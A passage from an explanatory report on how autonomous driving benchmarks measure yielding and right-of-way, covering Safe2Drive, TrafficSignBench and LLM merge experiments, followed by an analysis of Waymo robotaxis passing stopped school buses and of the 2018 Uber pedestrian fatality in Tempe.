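| Turns first, hits the oncoming car, then finishes the route | 60 | No |
| Waits a minute longer than necessary, then turns | 100 | Yes, if it finishes in time |
| Stops 40% of the way along and never moves again | 40 | No |

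The car in the second row broke the priority rule but still got a full score. A rule checker like the one for German intersections would report a violation. DriveCombo uses Bench2Drive's score for its fifteen routes, so it can also miss this kind of violation.

Bench2Drive reports a separate "Give Way" score, but it covers only two situations, with 10 routes in total. In one, an emergency vehicle approaches. In the other, an oncoming car strays into the lane of the ego vehicle, which has to move aside. This tests collision avoidance rather than right-of-way. Left turns across traffic and turns across a stream of cyclists are scored under other skills. The best models in the 2024 tests scored 50% on "Give Way".

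### Whether needless waiting costs anything

According to *SimLingo* (2025), which introduced one of the models tested below, Bench2Drive ignores CARLA's penalty for slow driving in both the driving score and the success rate. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, on which Bench2Drive is based, a car that is much slower than nearby traffic can lose up to 30% of its score for every quarter of the route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) adds that Bench2Drive also relaxes the time limit, so the same model scores higher than under CARLA's own rules.

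A car can therefore wait for a minute at an empty junction without penalty. But if it does nothing for 180 seconds, the simulator ends the route, and the car gets credit only for the distance it has covered.

Speed counts towards a separate measure, Efficiency. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of surrounding traffic at 20 evenly spaced points along the route and averages the results. A long wait happens in one place, so it probably affects only one or two of the 20 values.

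Waiting even improves the comfort score in Bench2Drive. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that the benchmark divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within set limits. A stationary car passes every segment, while moving cars mostly fail, partly because of programming errors such as comparing degrees with limits in radians.

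Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time the car stood still. UniAD and VAD stood still 46% and 48% of the time, and had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores. When the researchers corrected the errors and scored comfort by distance instead of time, the correlation fell to 0.06.

### Who is steering, and what the model knows

*Comfortably Stuck* also reports that the car doesn't always steer along the path the model planned. UniAD and VAD output a path, and Bench2Drive's controller turns it into steering and braking, but the controller sometimes steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some situations it did this in more than half of all frames. This can keep a car on the road when the model would have drifted off, or cancel a swerve that would have avoided someone.

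The researchers turned this behaviour off on a standard subset of 10 routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. They also tested a controller that used no sensors. It steered towards the next route point at a constant 5 m/s (11 mph), so it never slowed for anyone. It scored 48.57 and succeeded on two of the 10 routes, compared with three each for UniAD and VAD under the normal settings. A score of about 50 on these routes therefore doesn't show that a model yields.

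Newer models do far better. In the same researchers' runs on all 220 routes, SimLingo scored 87.68 and TFv6, which Safe2Drive calls LEAD, scored 94.47. Neither uses the faulty controller. But *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that Bench2Drive tests models in the same simulated towns where they train, so high scores don't show how they would drive somewhere new.

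Perception errors don't seem to explain all of the failures. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), the planner PLUTO received the exact positions of all road users from the simulator, along with the map and the state of the traffic lights. It still succeeded on only 36% of the routes, with a driving score of 64.74. When the researchers replaced this information with features that VAD's perception system extracted from camera images, the driving score fell only slightly, to 61.37. At least for this planner, most of the trouble seems to come after perception, in deciding what to do or carrying it out.

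### Safe2Drive: people who run out and people behind a bus

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) provides 100 new routes for Bench2Drive and keeps its scoring. In 75 routes, barrels and other objects mark a work zone. Another 10 involve jaywalking, and in most of these a child or an adult runs across in front of the car. The other 15 have a hidden vulnerable road user, such as a child behind a bus.

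The researchers ran two published models without further training. LEAD uses cameras, laser scanners and radar. SimLingo uses only cameras and is built on a small language model.

| Routes | LEAD, driving score | SimLingo, driving score | LEAD, routes with a collision | SimLingo, routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bench2Drive | 94.70 | 85.07 | – | – |
| Work zones | 39.11 | 33.29 | 27 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
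| Jaywalking | 40.64 | 55.76 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Hidden road users | 43.66 | 69.71 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| All 100 new routes | 39.95 | 41.00 | 43 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

LEAD scored higher than SimLingo on Bench2Drive but did worse with pedestrians, although 10 and 15 routes are too few to rank the two reliably. The overall drop reflects work zones more than yielding, because work zones make up three quarters of the routes. LEAD also got stuck on 33 of the 100 routes and SimLingo on 19, which lowers the driving score without anyone getting hit.

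The published collision counts are safer to use than the success rates, because the two sets of figures conflict. Of the 10 jaywalking routes, LEAD is recorded as succeeding on four and colliding on seven, so at least one route must count as both, which Bench2Drive's definition of success doesn't allow. SimLingo's figures for hidden road users overlap in the same way by at least three routes.

In one case, a child ran across the road on a stormy night. The child was visible to SimLingo's camera for 0.65 seconds before the car hit them at 35.9 km/h (22 mph). At that speed, the car covers about 6.5 m in that time. Braking at the 6 m/s² assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example, the car would have needed 8.3 m to stop even if SimLingo had reacted instantly. SimLingo could have avoided the child only by driving more slowly beforehand, braking harder or swerving.

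LEAD had 1.2 seconds after the child became visible. It alternately braked and sped up, and hit the child at 20.7 km/h (13 mph). If it was travelling at roughly that speed throughout, it had about 7 m and needed less than 6 m to stop, including the distance covered in a half-second reaction time, so steady braking might have been enough. The researchers determined when the child became visible by watching the video themselves, so it isn't clear whether LEAD failed to detect the child or detected them and braked badly.

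Safe2Drive mostly measures whether a car avoids collisions. In many places, a person who runs into the road away from a crossing has no priority, so a driver who hits them may have breached a duty of care but hasn't broken a right-of-way rule. Some of the hidden road users appear while the car is turning and may well have priority, but Sahu and colleagues don't score those cases separately. The clearest rule violations in their results are running red lights, which LEAD did on three routes and SimLingo on six.

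The paper also proposes a stricter score, in which a car loses 20% for each collision where it didn't brake in the last 20 frames before impact. This helps distinguish a car that reacted too late from one that didn't react. However, the result is then multiplied by a comfort score based on segments of time, so a car could again gain by standing still.

### Rendered pedestrians on a collision course

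CARLA's streets and people look artificial, which could cause a model trained on real video to make mistakes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*, instead put realistic pedestrians into recorded streets. They used real traffic videos to learn how people move in dangerous encounters, and rebuilt 88 scenes from nuScenes in 3D. They then added a pedestrian on a path chosen to conflict with a vehicle's, and rendered what the car's cameras would have recorded.

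Seven end-to-end models planned a path at regular intervals in each scene. The researchers graded the plans with HDScore, which combines measures of collisions, near-collisions, staying within the drivable area, comfort and route completion. The average score fell from 88.8 in the original scenes to 47.4 in the scenes with dangerous pedestrians. In those scenes, DiffusionDrive scored highest at 51.9 and UniAD lowest at 30.2.

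The average score for staying on the drivable area barely changed, from 98.1 to 98.0, but a car can stay on the road while driving straight at a pedestrian. The score for avoiding collisions fell from 96.9 to 84.0, and route completion fell from 96.9 to 60.3.

Most of the drop in HDScore therefore comes from route completion, which is the weakest part of the test. The test is open-loop, so even if a model plans to brake, the next images show the car where the recorded driver took it, closer to the pedestrian. Liu and colleagues end the route the first time a plan leads to a collision within half a second, when even a perfect plan may be too late to prevent it.

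The results fit this explanation. Six of the seven models completed between 60.7% and 63.7% of the route despite their very different designs, which suggests that the scenes largely determined where the routes ended. Running a careful human driver's plans through the same test would show how much of the drop is unavoidable.

This experiment also tests collision avoidance. The score doesn't depend on whether the pedestrian is on a crosswalk, has a green light or has stepped out illegally, so it can't show whether a model can identify who has the right of way.

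### TrafficSignBench: checking the rule itself

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) checks priority rules directly. It uses another simulator, MetaDrive, with real road layouts from Moscow, and its programs detect violations of 34 traffic signs under Russian traffic rules. The test has 5,800 drives in 29 types of situation, six of which concern priority at roundabouts, crosswalks and junctions without lights.

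When the ego vehicle approaches a main road where it has to give way, the researchers send a line of cars along that road so that it has traffic to yield to. A drive counts as a success only if the ego vehicle obeys the sign and reaches its destination, so one that waits forever at a yield sign fails.

The table shows results for some of the 17 planners. The first two columns cover all 29 types of situation, and the last covers only priority.

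| Planner | Reached destination | Collided | Obeyed priority sign and arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 73.7% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| PlanT-2 | 56.1% | 43.3% | 5.8% |
| Best version of a simple car-following program | 51.0% | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 74.8% | 12.0% | 57.2% |
| CaRL with the rules built in | 81.3% | 13.0% | 80.6% |
| PlanT-2 with the rules built in | 70.7% | 28.5% | 82.6% |

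CaRL usually reached its destination but almost never did so lawfully when it had to give way. In the *Comfortably Stuck* runs, a model of the same name scored 81.82 on Bench2Drive. The comparison is slightly unfair to the standard planners, which had no explicit access to the rules. Their scores show that ordinary training doesn't teach a planner to give way, not that the planners ignored signs they understood.

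Fine-tuning PlanT-2 on drives that obeyed the signs raised its priority score from 5.8% to 57.2%. To check that the planner was using the signs, the researchers left them in place but unlabelled in 120 of the priority drives, so it couldn't tell what they meant. Compliance fell from 71.4% to 18.5%. This is strong evidence that the planner had learned to connect signs with giving way, and wasn't just driving more cautiously everywhere.

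Smirnova and colleagues report that the fine-tuned planner complied with the rule for crosswalks and roundabouts in about 81% of drives. They don't give separate scores for stop and yield signs.

Some of the compliance figures are hard to reconcile. The paper counts 198 violations in 5,800 drives, or 3.4%. If 71.4% compliance were typical for priority signs, the 1,200 priority drives alone would contain about 340 violations. In the smaller sample, the planner obeyed the crosswalk sign every time, with or without its meaning, instead of about 81% of the time. The researchers may have counted unfinished drives differently in the two analyses. The scores that also require the car to arrive are more consistent, at 57.2% in the full test and 55.5% in the sample.

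TrafficSignBench is the only experiment here built to measure whether a car applies a priority rule. Its conditions are easy because the planners receive each sign's type as data and don't have to recognise it in an image. Most scenes also test only one rule, so they don't show whether a planner could handle an oncoming car and a pedestrian together.

### A merge where nobody has priority

Drivers sometimes have to work out who goes first without a rule. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) tested how language models handle this. They wanted to find out whether such models could stand in for human drivers in simulations, rather than to build a self-driving car.

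Two cars come out of tunnels on separate roads that join into one. Neither has priority, neither can steer, and the drivers can communicate only by speeding up or slowing down. Separate copies of the same language model control the two cars. Once per simulated second, each copy receives the speeds and distances as text, decides whether to merge first or yield, and writes an acceleration plan for the next four seconds. The simulator carries out the first second of each plan, then prompts the copies again.

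OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, each did 110 merges across 11 combinations of starting speeds and positions. The researchers compared the models with pairs of people who had done the same task in a driving simulator.

| | Human drivers | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges that ended in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
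| Both drivers clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Gemini's average gap, which excludes collisions, was almost identical to the human one, but Gemini crashed nine times as often. o3 never crashed, but it left more than twice the human gap, and both of its cars usually changed speed when one could have made room for the other.

Like people, the models were more likely to go first the further ahead their car would arrive if nobody changed speed. But given the same expected lead, people were less likely to go first in the faster car, while Gemini was more likely to and o3 showed no clear effect of speed.

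Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on Gemini's collision rate. Removing the instruction to drive like a human lowered it from 25.5% to 14.5%. Removing the step of choosing between merging and yielding raised it to 38.2%.

There was no priority rule to break, so Gemini's crashes are failures to avoid a collision. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on DriveCombo's single-rule questions but often failed to settle with a copy of itself who should go first, which suggests that exam scores are a poor guide to this skill. Using copies may have made the task harder, since two identical drivers in similar positions could easily make the same choice. Pairing each model with a human, or giving one road a yield sign, would show whether a different partner or a clear rule prevents the crashes.

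### Why the simulated pedestrian matters

Most pedestrians in the tests above don't watch the car and respond to it, as real pedestrians do. Those in Safe2Drive move along set paths, those in TrafficSignBench cross at set times, and the rendered ones can't react to a model's plan because the test is open-loop.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, September 2026) presents a simulated pedestrian, trained for CARLA, that responds to vehicles. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back. To make it more like a person, the researchers let it see only the nearest two vehicles in each lane, made its perception of distance less precise and delayed its movements by about a third of a second. It learned by trial and error, earning points for reaching the other side and losing them for collisions, near misses, delay and unnecessary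 running.

The resulting pedestrian showed ten habits that earlier studies had found in people. Among them:

- It hesitates at the kerb more often when traffic is heavy.
- It is more likely to cross in front of a car that will take longer to arrive.
- After a long wait, it accepts a gap that it had refused before.
- It starts crossing sooner if a yielding car approaches slowly or stops further back.
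- It sometimes steps out, changes its mind and goes back.

CARLA's standard pedestrian can hesitate and turn back, but according to the researchers' comparison, it doesn't adjust to the size of the gap or to signs that a car is yielding.

These habits change what a test can find. Suppose a car slows for a bend just before a crosswalk and then speeds up again. A pedestrian on a fixed schedule may cross safely before or after the car passes, but a responsive one may take the slowing as an offer to yield and step out just as the car accelerates. If the car stops and the pedestrian hesitates, each could wait for the other, and the test would show whether the car resolves the deadlock safely. A scripted pedestrian can also make a car look worse than it is by walking into a vehicle that a real person would have let pass.

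The new pedestrian doesn't see traffic lights, so it can't judge whether it has the right to cross, and the researchers trained it with vehicles' yielding to pedestrians turned off. For several of the habits, they compared the direction of the effect with human data but not its size. They also didn't test a driving model with the pedestrian, so it isn't known how LEAD or SimLingo would respond to it. Running both models on the same crossings with scripted and responsive pedestrians would show this. The test would also need a separate check of who had priority, to distinguish a car that yielded from one whose pedestrian got out of the way.

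## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin without hitting anyone, often in front of cameras. They broke the rule that a driver must stay stopped until the bus's red lights go off. A simulated car that did the same would pass most of the tests described above.

### From Atlanta to the recall

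On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out on the left and its crossing arm, a bar that makes children walk well clear of the bumper, out at the front. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then turned right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove off along its left side, passing near children who were getting off.

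NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened a defect investigation on 17 October after seeing a news report. It knew of only one incident, but judged it very likely there had been others because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The Atlanta incident prompted staff at the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from their bus cameras, which film vehicles passing the stop arm. They soon found Waymo cars among them. The bus drivers hadn't reported any, a district police officer said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. On 20 November, a lawyer for the district wrote to Waymo about 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove on.

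Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but the last car didn't get the new software until 17 November. Five of the 19 violations came after the assurance. The district's videos end on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so the five cars may have been running the old version. If so, these violations are little evidence of whether the update worked.

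The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, Topka (2025), who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had complied and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December, but it refused to suspend its service.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. None had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them. The recall filing put the fault and repair on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific repair to check.

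On 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus while students were boarding. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

### The cause that Waymo gave

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature meant to keep the company's cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, and Waymo installed it widely in mid-September. After that, some cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove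 on to clear its path.

Two of the four steps described at the beginning went wrong here. The system got the facts wrong by classifying itself as blocking a vehicle when it should have stayed where it was. It then prioritized getting out of the way over waiting for the lights to go off.

Waymo's update changed the ranking of priorities so that a car no longer puts moving aside above staying put for a signalling school bus. Censi and colleagues write this kind of ordering into a rulebook. A car should now stay put even if it wrongly calculates that it is in the way. The report mentions other improvements around school buses, but not whether Waymo also corrected the faulty predictions.

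Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, but the district had counted 19 violations by 14 November. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, the report leaves seven violations unexplained. Some of these may have had the same cause without leading to a citation.

The fault also affected only cars that had stopped or were stopping. In School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, district official Hafezizadeh describes some cars that reached the bus without stopping. A fault that makes a waiting car set off too early can't explain those cases.

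### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

The best-documented violation had a different cause. It happened at about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it from video. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

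1. A school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. A Waymo car with nobody in it, heading east in the left through lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
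5. Another vehicle passed the bus, using the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
6. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice but doesn't steer or brake. In this case the worker gave the car one piece of information, which was wrong. What the car did next was consistent with that answer, because drivers don't have to wait for a school bus that isn't signalling. A program checking the car against a formula would also have found no violation if it had used the worker's answer as its input, just as it would miss a violation involving a pedestrian the car hadn't detected.

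The recall couldn't have prevented this incident, because it changed how a car responds once the system has identified a bus as signalling. Here, the worker told the system that the bus wasn't signalling.

The NTSB hasn't yet reported why the worker answered "No". They may have had a poor view of the lights, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. Four vehicles had already driven past, which could have made the bus look as if it wasn't loading. It is also unclear what the car's cameras had detected. The car had stopped, so its system must have had some evidence that it should, and its cameras could presumably still detect two extended stop arms when the answer arrived. One of the most important open questions is whether the software compared the answer with that evidence.

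In a letter of 3 December, NHTSA (2025) had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria that the car or a remote worker uses to decide whether the car may proceed. Waymo's response was due on 20 January, eight days after the incident.

A wrong "No" is much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be about to cross, while a wrong "Yes" makes the car wait until the bus leaves. Waymo could therefore require more evidence for a "No", such as by asking a second worker or by requiring that the car's cameras detect no lights or stop arms for several seconds. Cars would then sometimes stand in the road longer than necessary, perhaps in front of an ambulance, but that seems acceptable near a bus that is picking up children.

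### What failed in each type of incident

The published evidence points to at least two different failures behind these violations.

| Incident | Step that probably failed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that stopped or slowed, then drove on to clear the way (autumn 2025) | Ranking the rules, after a wrong prediction | How many of the 19 Austin violations this explains |
| Car that stopped, asked and drove on (12 January 2026) | Seeing the facts, by the remote worker | Why the worker answered "No", and what the car had detected |
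| Cars that didn't stop before reaching the bus | Seeing the facts, or acting in time | Whether the system detected the bus and its signals |
| Car that passed a bus after nearly a minute of flashing lights (1 December 2025) | Unclear | Whether the car had stopped first, and whether a remote worker took part |

The Atlanta incident probably belongs in the first row, because Waymo dates the first known case of the fault to the same day, 22 September. But Waymo's report could be about a different car, since it describes one that slowed to 5 mph and doesn't name the city or mention a detour around the front of a bus.

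In the fourth row, a late signal is unlikely to be the cause, because the bus had been signalling for most of a minute.

Hafezizadeh also describes the cars as treating a school bus like a stop sign. A system that did this would have selected the wrong rule, and re-ranking the rules wouldn't help because the right one would never be triggered. Waymo's account is the better explanation for the autumn violations because it is more specific and comes from people who could examine the software. Nothing published so far rules out the stop-sign explanation for the violations after the update.

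Only the cars' internal records could settle this. NHTSA's letter asked for them, including each car's planned path and its predictions about nearby road users, and for a short explanation of the decision behind each possible violation. If the software recorded the stop arm as extended, the fault lies in how it selected or ranked the rules.

In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over a related fault, in which its cars failed to stay stopped for the hand signals of police directing traffic at junctions. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of them. The system has to remember an instruction to wait even when it can't see the officer, much as it has to remember who arrived first at an all-way stop. Waymo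 finished updating its cars on 6 November. The recall covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### Where the two investigations stand

The violations continued in 2026. Two days after the incident on East Oltorf Street, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus on a route for students with special needs. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, when the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). The agency later added a violation from 25 March, when a car passed a bus that had stopped to load and unload students (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

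The NTSB published its preliminary facts on 3 March and was still investigating in November. It intends to determine the probable cause and recommend changes, but it can't order Waymo to make them. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). That would put it between early 2027 and early 2028.

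NHTSA can require a recall. On 6 November 2026, it closed its original investigation and opened a "recall query", which examines whether the repair was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, about two thirds of the fleet. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update, and it now wants to find out what caused them.

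That finding shows that the update didn't end the problem, but the update may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the update and the new query. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if they had become much rarer.

Waymo's school bus violations in Austin appear to have become rarer. The school district counted 19 in the first 13 weeks of the school year and four more in the next nine weeks, so the rate fell from about 1.5 a week to less than one every two weeks. Part of that drop must be due to the winter holidays, when the buses don't run.

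The public figures also don't match NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update. Austin had at least 19 violations before the update was complete and about five known ones afterwards. Atlanta's public schools recorded six, but even if all six came after the update, most incidents would still have come before it. NHTSA must have counted incidents that the districts haven't published, or left out some that they have. Its definition is broad and includes passing a bus that has only begun to extend its stop arm. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that summarises the agency's filing.

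The same post quotes Waymo as saying that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools close for the summer and a car is much less likely to get a citation in a district whose buses have no cameras.

### Whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers

In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, and noted that none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Earlier, when Waymo announced its recall, he said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall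 to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The second figure is impressive, but it measures injuries across all of Waymo's driving. A car can have an excellent injury record and still break a particular yielding rule more often than human drivers do.

The absence of collisions in about 25 violations is also weak evidence. If each illegal pass carried an 11% chance of hitting someone, the chance of 25 passes without a collision would be 0.89^25, or about 5%. The record is therefore enough to rule out a risk that high, but a much smaller risk that would still be unacceptable near children could easily go unnoticed.

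Human drivers often break the rule. Hafezizadeh puts the number of illegal passes in Austin at a little over 7,000, and School Bus Fleet reports that people were driving in the vast majority of cases. On East Oltorf Street, the Waymo car was the first to stop, and the five other vehicles that passed the bus were all ordinary passenger vehicles.

If the 7,000 passes and Waymo's 23 covered the same period, Waymo would account for about one in 300. Whether that is good depends on how often its cars meet a stopped school bus:

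| Waymo's share of all vehicles that meet a stopped school bus | Its violation rate compared with the average |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About a third |
| 1 in 300 | About the same |
| 1 in 1,000 | More than three times as high |

Waymo could use its records to calculate how often its cars illegally pass stopped school buses, and NHTSA has asked how many times each car has encountered one. The company's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report contains no figures. Until Waymo publishes figures, no public evidence directly tests its claim about school buses in particular.

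The district's reply doesn't depend on the average. Its spokesperson, JJ Maldonado, objected that the violations had continued after the recall, and the district again asked Waymo for action. In a November letter, the district had argued that Waymo shouldn't keep endangering students while working on a fix. There is good reason to treat a fleet differently from human drivers, because a fault in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars, while one driver's bad habit affects only one. Waymo can also take all its cars off the road with a single decision.

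Complying with the request would have been expensive, since the pause would have covered more than eight hours of every school day. But a company that is confident in its fix can also set an end date for such a pause, and Waymo had its own test results to weigh against the district's videos.

Koopman argues that the recall did not fully fix the problem, and the violations in December, January and March support him. They are consistent with Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries, because the recall was meant to stop its cars from driving past stopped school buses, whether or not they hit anyone. Koopman also asks what could make the roads safer while the NTSB investigates, since its final report may take two years.

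### Who is answerable

Traffic law usually punishes the driver, and a robotaxi doesn't have one. Austin avoids this problem with a city ordinance that sends school-bus citations to the vehicle's registered owner, Waymo LLC. The district therefore doesn't have to establish whether the software or a remote worker made the mistake, and Waymo would be responsible for what happened on 12 January in either case.

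The penalty is small, at $300 per ticket, so tickets for all 19 early violations would have come to $5,700. A human driver might change their behaviour after one such fine, and Hafezizadeh noted a fall in repeat offenders. For Waymo, the tickets probably mattered more as evidence, because they gave NHTSA dated incidents to ask about. Waymo could have faced much larger fines from NHTSA if it had failed to answer the December letter properly, up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million in total.

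California's Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in 2024, lets a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, starting on 1 July 2026. Unlike Austin's ordinance, the law also covers violations other than passing a stopped school bus, such as failing to yield to a pedestrian, and doesn't require a camera on a bus.

The strongest sanction is to withdraw permission to drive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did this in November 2026, barring Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Rivers reports that the department called the problem an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway trips nationwide. The ban did not concern school buses, but it took the cars off the affected roads before a repair was ready. Austin's school district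 had asked for that kind of suspension a year earlier but had no power to order it.

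## Robotaxis and pedestrians crossing the road

Unlike a stopped school bus, a person crossing the road usually has no flashing lights or stop arm to show drivers that they must wait. Whether a driver has to yield depends largely on where the person is crossing. Automated cars have hit pedestrians who should have yielded to them, and have alarmed others who had priority but were not hit.

### A woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

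On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car at about 45 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. There was no crosswalk where the woman crossed. Arizona law required her to yield to all vehicles there, but also required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on the road.

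According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was already in the road about 107 m ahead. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
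| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Moves into the car's path |

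The software predicted an object's movement partly from its type. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown it moving steadily across the road regardless of its type.

Even if the software had recognised her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It treated pedestrians as intending to cross only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could predict a crossing from a person's speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", although Uber's operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

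Uber's software in effect treated a rule for pedestrians as a prediction of their behavior. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes a similar assumption about people on the sidewalk, but requires the car to brake once someone has stepped out far enough ahead. The Tempe car had enough room to stop. It was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact, and with a half-second response it could have stopped in about 52 m, even within the software's braking limits.

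Those limits were 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which braking builds up. At that rate, the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. If avoiding a crash required more than this, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the pause because it was worried about false alarms. If full braking still couldn't prevent the crash after the pause, the software only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

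Removing the pause would not have helped much by itself. The car was traveling at 43 mph with about 22 m left, and braking at once within the jerk limit would have slowed it only to about 35 mph before impact. With the same maximum braking and the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, which is still dangerous but much less likely to kill.

The operator didn't intervene in time because she was looking down, away from the road, for about five of the last six seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors, which were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk. The agency doesn't assign legal fault, so its findings don't settle how to divide the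 blame.

Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. Uber also removed the pause and allowed full braking to make a crash less severe. In Uber's own simulation of the accident, the new version recognised the woman at 88 m and stopped in time.

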